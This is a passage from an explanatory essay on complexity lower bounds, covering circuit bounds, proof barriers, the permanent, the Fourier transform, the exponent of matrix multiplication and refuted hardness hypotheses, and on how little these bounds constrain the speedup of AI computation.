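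Claus-Peter Schnorr proved a lower bound of 2n gates in 1974, and Norbert Blum proved one of 3n in 1984. In 2022, Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang raised the record only to 3.1n, minus a term that grows more slowly than n. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) mentions an improvement to 3.5n by Om Swostik Mishra and Rahul Santhanam. *A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) proves a bound of about 2.43n for 3-SAT and cites one of about 4n for another explicit function. For 20 inputs, 4n is 80 gates, whereas the counting argument shows that nearly every function needs more than 30,000.

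Much stronger bounds exist for circuits that obey extra restrictions. In the 1980s, Johan Håstad showed that some explicit functions need a number of gates exponential in √n if the circuit has at most three layers of gates, each combining any number of inputs. In October 2026, OpenAI found an explicit function that needs even more. These bounds don't apply to real computers, which don't have to work in three layers. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that the field lacked the tools to prove strong unconditional lower bounds, which is why theorists relied on unproved assumptions.

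### Three barriers

Three theorems, which theorists call barriers, show that large families of proofs cannot settle whether P equals NP.

The oldest barrier is relativization, which limits what diagonalization can prove. Suppose every program may consult an oracle, a black box that answers questions of one fixed kind in a single step. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem still works, because a program that simulates another can pass the other program's questions to the oracle. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which they differ. The second oracle hides 2ⁿ bits, and the problem is whether any of them is a 1. Anyone who is told the right position can check it with one question, but finding it may take 2ⁿ questions.

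A proof that remains valid with every oracle would give the same answer in both cases, so it cannot settle the question. A successful proof has to use some fact about how programs compute that stops being true when they can consult an oracle.

Arithmetization, a technique that turns logical formulas into polynomials, can produce proofs of this kind. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and the variables can then take values other than 0 and 1. Theorists used it around 1990 to prove that IP equals PSPACE. IP contains the problems for which an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover can convince an efficient checker that asks random questions. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The result implies that IP contains every problem that quantum computers solve efficiently. Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (2026) that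 Adam Bouland and colleagues have constructed an oracle with which this implication is false, so the proof that IP equals PSPACE must fail with that oracle.

Arithmetization raised hopes of getting past the first barrier, but in 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that it faces another, called algebrization. They let programs consult a polynomial version of the oracle, which also accepts numbers other than 0 and 1. Proofs by arithmetization usually still work with these extended oracles. But P equals NP with some of them and not with others, so combining diagonalization and arithmetization in the known ways isn't enough to settle whether P equals NP.

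In 1994, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found the remaining barrier, natural proofs, which applies to arguments about circuits. Many of these arguments identify a property that no function with small circuits has, then show that some explicit function has it. Usually, most random functions also have the property, and a program can test for it in a reasonable time, given the complete table of a function's values. Razborov and Rudich called proofs that use such a property natural.

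However, a test of this kind could break codes. Cryptographers design pseudorandom functions, which small circuits can compute with a secret key, but whose tables look random to anyone without the key. The test would tell them apart from truly random functions, because random functions usually have the property and functions with small circuits never do. So if sufficiently secure pseudorandom functions exist, natural proofs can't show that an explicit function needs circuits larger than every polynomial. The refutation of ETH in October 2026 doesn't remove this barrier, which requires that breaking an m-bit key take about 2^(m^ε) steps for some ε above zero. That can be far fewer than the 2^(cm) steps that ETH postulated for 3-SAT.

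### Finding duplicates with a Boolean circuit

OpenAI's November 2026 proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 included the first lower bound above a fixed multiple of n for an explicit function on unrestricted Boolean circuits. As Maier explains, the proof shows that a faster matrix multiplication algorithm could be used to repeatedly compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. A separate argument shows that these networks can't shrink below a certain size, so the faster algorithm can't exist.

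OpenAI had not pointed out that the argument about networks also gives a bound for ordinary circuits. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed this while reading OpenAI's paper, which Zamir called "poorly written, long and obfuscated". *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) credits the circuit bound to another researcher, Weis, and extends it to satisfiability problems written in particular ways.

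The element distinctness problem asks whether all the words in a list are different. The list has 2^w words of 2w bits each, so for w = 20 it has about a million 40-bit words. If n is the total number of bits, any circuit of two-input gates that solves the problem needs more than n(w^η − 3)/4 gates once w is large enough, where η is a positive constant whose value nobody has worked out. Since w grows roughly like log n, the bound grows like n(log n)^η. The best sorting networks, which bring equal words next to each other, give circuits with about n log n gates, so the minimum number of gates lies somewhere between the two.

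OpenAI's computer-checked proof covered only its own type of network, in which every node is connected to at most three bits. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), by the proof-checking site Go Check Yourself, supplied a computer-checked translation from a circuit with s gates to a network with at most n + 3s + 2 nodes, so a lower bound for networks gives one for circuits.

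The theoretical achievement was a bound that eventually exceeds every constant multiple of n, but at practical sizes the formula gives almost nothing. Even if η were 1/2, it would exceed 4n only for lists of more than 2³⁶¹ words, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### The permanent and the determinant

A day before that paper appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a lower bound that theorists had sought since the late 1970s. It concerns two similar-looking functions of a matrix, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n matrix, the permanent is a sum of n! products, and the determinant is the same sum with minus signs in front of half of the products.

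The determinant's minus signs make many terms cancel, and a program can compute it in about n³ steps. The best known methods for the permanent take about 2ⁿ steps. For n = 50, that is about a quadrillion steps, compared with 125,000 for the determinant. Leslie Valiant conjectured that no algebraic circuit of polynomial size computes the permanent. An algebraic circuit starts from the matrix entries and constants, and its gates add or multiply two earlier results. Theorists write the conjecture as VP ≠ VNP. VP contains the families of polynomials that have polynomial-size circuits (with limits on their degree and number of variables), and VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of these polynomials. The permanent is among the hardest members of VNP.

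Earlier bounds covered only weaker models of computation. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) lists a result that circuits with a fixed number of layers need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a lower bound of order n⁴/log n for formulas, which can't reuse an intermediate result. The November proofs apply to circuits that can have any number of layers and reuse results freely.

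Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares lower bounds that Anthropic and OpenAI proved on the size of circuits for the permanent. Anthropic's bound is exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) and OpenAI's is exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))), where Ω stands for an unspecified constant factor in the exponent. Both hold over every number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the permanent and the determinant are equal. Zhou cites a later, even stronger OpenAI bound for polynomials on m-by-m tables, of the form exp(c(log m)²/(log log m)²).

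All of these bounds grow faster than any polynomial, but slowly. Anthropic's bound is equivalent to n raised to the power c(log n)^(1/3). With c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, it requires about 3 million gates for n = 1,000, when the matrix alone has a million entries. The best known method would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

Fortnow outlines Anthropic's proof in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proof has two cases, one using matrix rank and the other diagonalization. Natural proofs typically use rank. In an older post, *Arithmetic natural proofs theory is sought*, Aaronson says that most known arguments about arithmetic circuits build matrices from a table of a function's values and compute their ranks, which a program can do efficiently. If arithmetic pseudorandom functions existed, such arguments couldn't show that the permanent needs arithmetic circuits of more than polynomial size. The difficulty was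 constructing those functions.

Aaronson suggests that diagonalization may have helped the new proofs avoid this barrier. Diagonalization builds one particular function that differs from every function small circuits compute, rather than testing for a property that most random functions share. The proof therefore doesn't have to provide an efficient test that could also break pseudorandom functions. Aaronson couldn't yet explain how the proofs avoid an algebraic version of the relativization barrier.

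There is also indirect evidence that efficient tests have limits in algebra. Kumar, Ramya and colleagues (2020) showed in *If VNP is hard, then so are equations for it* that if the permanent requires circuits of exponential size, no efficiently computable polynomial test can separate VNP from more complicated polynomials. That assumption remains unproved because the November bounds are well short of exponential.

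None of this gives a comparable bound for programs that work with bits. An algebraic circuit has to produce the right polynomial for all possible numbers. A program whose inputs are all 0 or 1 can take shortcuts, such as replacing x² with x, and it can branch or round. Fortnow gives another reason to think algebraic circuits are weaker. Checking whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero is easy, because a nonzero polynomial will almost certainly give a nonzero value when evaluated at random numbers. For Boolean circuits, the corresponding problem is checking whether any input makes the output 1, which is NP-complete even for circuits with two layers.

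Theorists disagree about how soon stronger bounds will follow. Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof that P differs from NP, by a person or a machine. A commenter objects that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that ruling out every possible packing of spheres also once looked hopeless. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), two days after the permanent results, that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far".

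### The Fourier transform

OpenAI's other lower bound from that week concerns the Fourier transform, which engineers compute all the time. It converts N samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of N frequencies. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about N log N operations. For six decades, nobody knew whether the log N factor was necessary.

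The model of computation here is the linear circuit, in which each gate forms a weighted sum of two earlier values, with any constants as weights. A circuit's size is its number of gates. OpenAI proved that N(log N)^(1/2+o(1)) gates are both sufficient and necessary, where o(1) shrinks toward zero as N grows. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) gives the lower bound more exactly as a constant times N√(log N). According to Maier, nobody had previously shown, without restricting the circuits, that any explicit linear map needs more than a fixed multiple of N gates. The bound still holds when some kinds of error are allowed in the output, which is rare among results of this type.

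An older lower bound seems to contradict the new algorithm. In 1973, Jacques Morgenstern showed that the Fourier transform takes at least (N/2) log₂ N gates if no constant in the circuit exceeds 1 in absolute value. He treated the N samples as coordinates in N-dimensional space, where the transform multiplies volumes by N^(N/2). With constants this small, each gate can at most double the largest volume that the values computed so far can span, so reaching N^(N/2) takes at least log₂(N^(N/2)) = (N/2) log₂ N gates.

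Both results are correct, and together they imply that the new circuits must use constants larger than 1 once N is large. On a real chip, which rounds every number, large constants can magnify the rounding errors. Maier adds that the model doesn't count data movement, which takes most of the time in practice. The possible speedup is modest anyway. For a million samples, log₂ N is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so a perfect implementation would be at most four to five times faster, ignoring constant factors.

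### How far these bounds are from an AI workload

Language models don't compute permanents, and the usual designs don't rely on Fourier transforms. Developers can find duplicates in training text with an ordinary program that takes a negligible share of the computing. The exact result for the Fourier transform could limit a design that used it heavily, but only for circuits whose gates are counted as in OpenAI's theorem.

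Even if the bounds applied, they would be too small. Suppose someone proved that the function a language model computes needs at least 4n gates, the best multiple of n that anyone has proved for an explicit function. A text of 100,000 tokens, at 17 bits per token, has n = 1.7 million bits, so the bound would be 6.8 million gates. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations on that text, not counting attention, and each operation takes at least about a hundred gates on average. The theorem would therefore leave room to reduce the number of gates by a factor of about 300 billion. Multiplying the bound by log n, which is more than the element distinctness theorem could provide, would still leave room for a reduction by a factor of more than ten billion.

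## Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication is a fairer test of whether lower bounds matter to AI, because it makes up nearly all the arithmetic that language models do. The exact rate at which the number of operations must grow with matrix size has also been known since November 2026.

### Seven products instead of eight

Take two 2-by-2 matrices, one with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the other with rows (e, f) and (g, h). The schoolbook method computes the four entries of their product as ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg and cf + dh, which takes eight multiplications and four additions. Strassen noticed in 1969 that seven multiplications are enough:

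p₁ = (a + d)(e + h), p₂ = (c + d)e, p₃ = a(f − h), p₄ = d(g − e)

p₅ = (a + b)h, p₆ = (c − a)(e + f), p₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top right entry is p₃ + p₅ = (af − ah) + (ah + bh) = af + bh. The bottom left is p₂ + p₄, the top left is p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇, and the bottom right is p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆.

This is inefficient for single numbers, since it replaces one multiplication with 14 extra additions. But the letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix. A program can cut two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices into four blocks each and apply the same formulas, which remain valid because every product has its factor from the first matrix on the left. This avoids one of the eight block products, or about 8.6 billion multiplications, but requires about 59 million extra additions.

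The program can multiply the blocks the same way, cutting them into smaller blocks until it reaches single numbers. Each halving multiplies the number of products by seven instead of eight, so the total grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807. Similarly, repeating any fixed scheme that multiplies v-by-v matrices in r products on blocks gives an exponent of log r / log v.

### From 2.81 to 9/4

Theorists write ω for the lowest exponent that any algorithm can approach. In 1979, Dario Bini and colleagues lowered the upper bound on ω to 2.7799, using schemes with a small error that approaches zero as a parameter is adjusted. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd lowered the bound to about 2.376 in a 1990 paper. For the next three and a half decades, the records came from analyzing one of their identities more and more finely with a technique called the laser method.

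The exponent fell to 2.371552 in 2024 and 2.371339 in 2025. In August 2026 it fell to 2.371177 with the help of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose and improve programs. For matrices with 4,096 rows, the last improvement would reduce the work by about 0.1%, even if the constant factors stayed the same.

Theorists knew that the laser method was nearing its limit. *Multiply n x n matrices in n^2.371338 time*, an entry in a catalog of open problems, describes a 2015 theorem by Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall. The theorem showed that the classical version of the method could not reach an exponent below 2.3725, and that even broad generalizations could not go below about 2.3078.

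OpenAI started from a different identity, about multiplying polynomials, and reached 2.258 on September 24, 2026 and 9/4 on October 2. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October results, notes that the 13-page proof of 9/4 is non-constructive and gives "no competitive finite matrix size". The proof shows that suitable algorithms exist without writing one down.

Other researchers quickly reworked the proof. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) lists seven such papers, including constructive versions by Pass and by Amir Shpilka. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended the bound from the complex numbers to every field (a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division by anything except zero). It also proved that OpenAI's ingredients could not yield an exponent below 9/4.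 At the time, this result limited only that method, just as earlier results had limited only the laser method.

### Polynomial packing

Pass starts with the task of multiplying one polynomial A(z) by c + 1 others, P₁, P₂, …, P_(c+1). The obvious method takes c + 1 polynomial multiplications. Pass instead forms the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃, …, P_c − zP_(c+1) and multiplies each by A. Multiplying by z only shifts a polynomial's coefficients by one place.

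If the program now shifts the c results by 0, 1, 2, … places and adds them up, nearly everything cancels. What remains is

A·P₁ − z^c · A·P_(c+1)

When c is large enough, A·P₁ occupies only the low-order digits of the sum and the other term only the high-order digits, so the program can read off A·P₁. Subtracting A·P₁ from the sum leaves a shifted copy of A·P₂. The same step then gives A·P₃ and the remaining products.

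So c multiplications have produced c + 1 products. This alone saves nothing, because each difference is one coefficient longer than the polynomials it came from. The saving comes from the empty places between the two remaining terms. Pass multiplies the coefficients of one more polynomial, Q, by a tiny number ε and adds one of them to each difference. The middle coefficients of A·Q, multiplied by ε, then appear in the empty places, and dividing by ε recovers them. Everywhere else, Q contributes only an error that shrinks with ε, and a technique of Bini's removes it completely at the end. The c multiplications now yield c + 2 results.

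Using the trick in many variables at once multiplies the gain. With 2d variables, c^(2d) multiplications yield (c + 2)^(2d) results. Pass has to discard many because they have the wrong form, but at least one in d + 1 is usable. The gain grows exponentially with d, so it soon outweighs this loss.

To get from polynomials to matrices, Pass lets the coefficients themselves be matrices. Each round of packing replaces products of large matrices with products of smaller ones, attached to longer polynomials. After enough rounds the matrices have a fixed size, and standard polynomial multiplication does the rest. The outcome is a fixed scheme like Strassen's, with an exponent as close as one likes to

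(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

The logarithm in the numerator measures how much longer the polynomials become, and the one in the denominator measures the extra results. With c = 2 the formula gives 3, the same as the schoolbook method. With c = 4 it gives 2.56, and with c = 10 it gives 2.367, which beats the laser method. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

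Pass points out that a packing with a ratio of 4/3 instead of 3/2 would lower the exponent to 2. Less than a month later, it turned out that no such packing exists.

### The matching lower bound

Before November 2026, the best lower bounds were barely higher than n², the number of entries a program has to write down. Markus Bläser had shown that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least about 2.5n² multiplications, which still allows the exponent, ω, to be 2. Many theorists expected ω to be 2, and Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in this. He had doubted it, but he never expected a lower bound on ω above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

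OpenAI's theorem of November 24 states that ω = 9/4 over every field. It applies to algebraic circuits with division, which may use any constants and be completely different for each n. It therefore covers algorithms that no person or AI system could ever find.

The proof is by contradiction. Maier explains that an algorithm that beat 9/4 could compress networks for element distinctness below their minimum size. The compression relies on a geometric picture, which also explains where 9/4 comes from. OpenAI assigns a value to every computation of this general kind so that no algorithm can turn a lower-value computation into a higher-value one. A matrix product involves three matrices, the two inputs and the output, and each pair shares an index. If the three matrices are placed at three points in a space, the value of a q-by-q product is log q times the sum of the three distances between the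 points.

The bound comes from an arrangement in which the points are the tips of a tripod with arms of length 1. The distance between two tips, measured along the arms, is 2, so the three distances add up to 6. According to Zhou, a single bit shared by all three points has a value of 8/3 in this arrangement, so r separate multiplications have a value of (8/3) log r. An algorithm that multiplies q-by-q matrices in r multiplications turns the separate multiplications into a matrix product, so (8/3) log r must be at least 6 log q. Therefore r is at least q^(9/4).

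This calculation takes three lines. The hard part is showing that consistent values exist for all computations at once, and most of the paper's 111 pages go into deriving the compression from the picture. The earlier October proof showed that no consistent set of these values gives a ratio above 9/4.

OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem covers programs that add, subtract and multiply, where each operation counts as one step, and it applies to rectangular matrices as well as square ones. It leaves out division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the roughly 258,000 lines of code, and two independent checking programs accepted them. The Lean version doesn't include the bound for each particular matrix size, so that bound depends on the written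 proof.

### A thousandfold at most

The bound for particular matrix sizes, n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, is the useful part for a forecast. Theorems about growth rates usually don't give such a definite constant, but this one does because any fixed scheme can be repeated on blocks. If a scheme like Strassen's multiplied 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in fewer than 4,096^(9/4) products, repeating it would give an exponent below 9/4, which is impossible. The factor of 1/2 allows for circuits less restricted than Strassen's scheme, such as those that multiply two sums that each contain entries from both matrices.

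For n = 4,096, which is 2¹², the minimum is 2²⁶ multiplications, or 67 million. The schoolbook method takes 2³⁶, or 69 billion, so no algorithm can save more than a factor of 1,024. In general, the largest saving the theorem permits is 2n^(3/4):

| Rows, n | Schoolbook | Strassen, down to single numbers | Lower bound | Largest permitted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.1 billion | 282 million | 3.0 million | 362-fold |
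| 4,096 | 69 billion | 14 billion | 67 million | 1,024-fold |
| 16,384 | 4.4 trillion | 678 billion | 1.5 billion | 2,896-fold |
| 65,536 | 281 trillion | 33 trillion | 34 billion | 8,192-fold |

The new theorem settled the exponent after 57 years, but at these sizes it is only a little stronger than Bläser's earlier bound. For n = 4,096, a typical size, the theorem's minimum is 4n², compared with Bläser's 2.5n², which lowers the limit on the saving from about 1,640-fold to 1,024-fold. Below about 625 rows, Bläser's bound is still the stronger of the two.

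Still, the limit is low enough to matter for a takeoff model. At the matrix sizes language models use, faster algorithms for multiplying the same matrices could contribute only about three of the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden allow for. The rest would have to come from changing which products a system computes or how accurately it computes them.

Even the three factors are almost entirely unachievable at present. Strassen's method, applied recursively down to single numbers, would reduce the multiplications for n = 4,096 by a factor of five. Pass describes the constructive 9/4 algorithm as galactic. With the constants in the proof, it is guaranteed to need fewer multiplications than the schoolbook method only for matrices with more than 10¹⁰⁰ rows, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A better algorithm at practical sizes has not been ruled out,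 but there is no evidence that one could save anywhere near a thousandfold, because the theorem gives only a minimum.

### What fast multiplication achieves on chips

AI companies mostly multiply matrices by the schoolbook method, using programs that engineers have tuned for each chip, which leaves little to gain. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) describes new programs that beat the best setting of Nvidia's library by an average of 4.94% on the B200, a recent data-center chip, and by 2.12% on a workstation chip. *CUDA-L2* (2025) used a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write programs for the older A100, and these beat the library's self-tuning version by 11.4%.

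To do better than the chip's peak rate would allow, one has to perform fewer multiplications. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *FalconGEMM*, built a system that picks a Strassen-like scheme to suit the chip and the shapes of the matrices. The schemes it can draw on include these:

| Matrices, in blocks | Schoolbook products | Fast scheme | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 times 2×2 | 8 | 7 (Strassen) | 12.5% |
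| 3×3 times 3×3 | 27 | 23 (Laderman) | 14.8% |
| 4×4 times 4×5 | 80 | 63 (AlphaTensor) | 21.3% |
| 3×4 times 4×5 | 60 | 47 (AlphaTensor) | 21.7% |
| 4×4 times 4×4 | 64 | 49 (Strassen, twice) | 23.4% |

On two Nvidia chips and several ordinary processors, FalconGEMM ran 7.59% to 17.85% faster than the manufacturers' libraries. The average gain was 11.46% to 18.12% when language and video models processed their input. One round of Strassen's method could give a speedup of at most 14%, and two rounds at most 31%, so FalconGEMM achieves a good part of what its schemes allow. The choice of test chips may have helped. One of them, the H20, which Nvidia made for China, has unusually little arithmetic capacity for its memory speed, so saving arithmetic helps more than it would on an H100.

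Memory is the main obstacle. A fast scheme adds up blocks of each input, multiplies, and combines the results. If a chip writes all the intermediate blocks to its main memory and reads them back, moving the data can use up the time saved. Zhu and colleagues reduce this traffic by merging the steps. But each further round of Strassen's method works on smaller blocks, where additions take more time relative to multiplications, so nobody runs all 12 rounds on a matrix with 4,096 rows.

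AI systems have themselves looked for better schemes. AlphaTensor, which Google DeepMind published in 2022, learned to find them by playing a single-player game in which shorter solutions score higher. It found a scheme for 4-by-4 matrices that needs 47 products but works only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 48 products that works for complex numbers. DeepMind called this a significant advance over AlphaTensor in its announcement, quoted in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*. Going from 49 products to 48 saves another 2%. Repeating the new scheme down to single numbers at n = 4,096 would make the total saving 5.6-fold instead of fivefold.

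DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide large matrix products into pieces for Google's chips. This involved no new multiplication scheme, but it was more useful to AI. It made one important program in Gemini's training 23% faster and shortened the training as a whole by 1%, which is a small but real example of AI improving the software that trains AI.

### The price in accuracy

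Fast schemes also magnify rounding errors, because they add large quantities that later have to cancel. The problem grows as AI developers move to 8-bit numbers, which hold at most two or three significant digits. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in fp8* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied all the ways to multiply 2-by-2 blocks exactly in seven products. In its model of rounding, each has at least 5/3 times the typical error of the schoolbook method, and Strassen's original version has twice the error.

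This is also a lower bound, but on error rather than work, and the error compounds with each round. Fully reducing a 4,096-row matrix takes 12 rounds, which would cut the work fivefold but multiply the typical error by (5/3)¹², or about 460, even with the most accurate version. One or two rounds would be more tolerable. In two language models with about 70 billion parameters each, Xie and colleagues found that the most accurate version removed between 10% and 55% of the extra prediction error caused by Strassen's original version.

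*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines how rounding in fast schemes can let one row of a matrix affect the results for another. In a language model, each row of one matrix belongs to a position in a text, and earlier positions must not depend on later ones. Fast schemes add different rows together and rely on the unwanted terms to cancel. With rounded numbers, those terms cancel only approximately, so a later word can slightly change the output for an earlier one. When a chip handles several requests together, one user's text can leak into another's results in the same way. Exact whole-number arithmetic avoids both problems.

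### What the theorem leaves open

Since the theorem requires exact answers, lower precision is the most obvious way around it. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (2026) cites specifications for Nvidia's Rubin chip that give a peak of 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 4.0 × 10¹⁵ with 16-bit numbers. Halving the length of the numbers makes the chip up to 4.4 times as fast, which is nearly the factor by which all 12 rounds of Strassen's method would reduce the number of multiplications. But developers can't halve the length many more times.

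The lower bound also applies to an approximate scheme if adjusting a parameter can make its error arbitrarily small, because Bini's technique turns such a scheme into an exact one with practically the same exponent. The bound doesn't cover methods that accept a fixed error, such as computing only a random sample of the terms in each sum. Neural networks tolerate a fair amount of error, but no theorem establishes how much.

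The theorem also treats both matrices as arbitrary. When a trained model runs, one of them is usually a matrix of parameters that stays the same for every input. Developers can study this matrix in advance and write a program tailored to it. If most of its entries are close to zero, the program can skip those entries. If it is nearly the product of two thin matrices, the program can multiply by those instead. Replacing a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with a 4,096-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-4,096 matrix cuts the number of multiplications by a factor of 32. During training the parameters keep changing, so a program tailored to them would soon be out of date.

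The shape of the matrices also matters. Suppose a chip generates text for 64 users at once and has to multiply a 64-by-4,096 matrix by a 4,096-by-4,096 table, where 64 is the square root of 4,096. Amanov and colleagues proved that the exponent for products of this shape is exactly 2, compared with 2.5 for the schoolbook method. Any program for an arbitrary table has to read all its entries, which gives a trivial lower bound. The theory of matrix multiplication adds almost nothing to that bound for such products, because in the limit of very large matrices the number of operations hardly has to exceed the number of entries.

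Most importantly, developers can design models that need fewer multiplications. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups and uses only a few of the groups for each token. *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices* reports on one example, Nemotron 3 Super 120B-A12B. As its name indicates, it has 120 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion per token, so it does about a tenth of the parameter arithmetic of a model that uses all 120 billion. It may be slightly less capable than such a model, but this one design choice already reduces multiplications by more than any known fast scheme could at n = 4,096.

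## Lower bounds that rest on unproved hypotheses

Sorting by comparisons has a lower bound that nearly matches the best algorithm, and since OpenAI's theorem of November 2026, the exponent of matrix multiplication has had a matching bound too. Such cases are rare. For many other problems, the textbook method has gone decades without a major improvement, but nobody can prove that it is optimal. Theorists therefore turned to conditional lower bounds, which assume that one well-studied problem has no faster algorithm and show that many other problems would then have no faster algorithm either. These bounds cover far more of everyday computing than unconditional ones do, including the attention step in language models. But they are only as reliable as their assumptions, and in October 2026 AI systems refuted four of the most widely used assumptions.

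### How a reduction transfers hardness

The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) concerns k-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition involves at most k variables. As k grows, the older algorithms get closer to exhaustive search. SETH is the hypothesis that this is true of every algorithm, so that for any fixed saving, such as taking 2^(0.99n) steps instead of 2ⁿ, there is some k for which no algorithm achieves it.

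In 2005, Ryan Williams used a reduction to connect SETH to the orthogonal vectors problem (OV), which looks quite different. The input to OV is two lists of N vectors, each a row of zeros and ones. The problem is to decide whether any vector in one list is orthogonal to any vector in the other, meaning that the two never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about N² steps, multiplied by the length of the vectors.

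To turn a formula into such lists, split its n variables into two halves. Each half has 2^(n/2) possible settings, and each setting becomes one vector with a position for every condition in the formula. The program writes 0 if the setting already satisfies the condition and 1 if it doesn't. Suppose the formula has four variables and these conditions:

- x₁ or x₃
- not x₁, or x₂, or x₄
- not x₂, or not x₃

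Setting x₁ to true and x₂ to false satisfies all but the middle condition, which gives the vector (0, 1, 0). Setting x₃ to false and x₄ to true gives (1, 0, 0). These vectors are orthogonal, so each condition is satisfied by at least one of the settings, and together they make the formula true. Setting x₃ to true and x₄ to false instead gives (0, 1, 1). This vector and (0, 1, 0) both have a 1 in the middle position, because neither setting satisfies the middle condition.

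A formula with 40 variables gives two lists of about a million vectors each. Comparing all pairs takes about a trillion comparisons, as many as there are settings of the 40 variables, so the translation alone saves no time. But an algorithm that solved OV in N^1.9 steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps for every k, since N = 2^(n/2). If SETH is true, k-SAT can't be solved that fast for every k, so no such OV algorithm exists.

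A k-SAT formula can have around n^k conditions, which would make the vectors very long. Sparsification replaces the formula with a manageable number of formulas, each with a number of conditions proportional to n. The vectors then need only about c log N positions for some constant c, so SETH implies that OV is hard even for short vectors.

### The hypotheses and the evidence for them

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It is weaker than SETH because it requires only that 3-SAT take at least 2^(cn) steps for some c above zero. Two other hypotheses concern problems that programs already solve in polynomial time.

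The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. A program can sort the numbers and then, for each one, search for two others that bring the sum to zero by moving two pointers inward from the ends of the list. This takes about n steps per number, or n² in total. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest distance between every two of n places in a road network. The textbook method takes the places one at a time and checks, for each of the n² pairs, whether a route through that place is shorter, for a total of n³ steps. Before 2026, theorists had improved both methods only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n.

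| Hypothesis | Steps assumed necessary | Steps achieved in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | about n² | n^1.9992 |
| APSP | about n³ | n^2.9995 |
| ETH | 2^(cn) for 3-SAT, for some c > 0 | 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) |
| SETH | nearly 2ⁿ for k-SAT as k grows | 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) for each k |

The first two rows apply to the word RAM, an idealized ordinary computer that handles a number of about log n bits in one step.

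The theorist Bill Gasarch wrote down the reasons for believing these hypotheses two years before they were refuted, and published the notes in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Gasarch had two arguments for P ≠ NP: many people had failed to find a fast algorithm for SAT, and such an algorithm would also solve every other problem in NP. He found the second more convincing, and regretted that the other hypotheses had nothing comparable. The evidence for them was largely that people had tried and failed to refute them.

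Reductions seemed to strengthen this evidence. For example, finding the second-shortest route between two places is equivalent to APSP. So is finding the smallest total weight of edits needed to turn one tree-shaped diagram into another, a calculation biologists use to compare RNA molecules. A much faster algorithm for any of these problems would give one for all of them, so researchers in several fields had been testing the same hypothesis, often without meaning to.

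### How 3SUM and shortest paths fell

Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm that refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplified and extended the algorithm, and Claude verified the main results in Lean.

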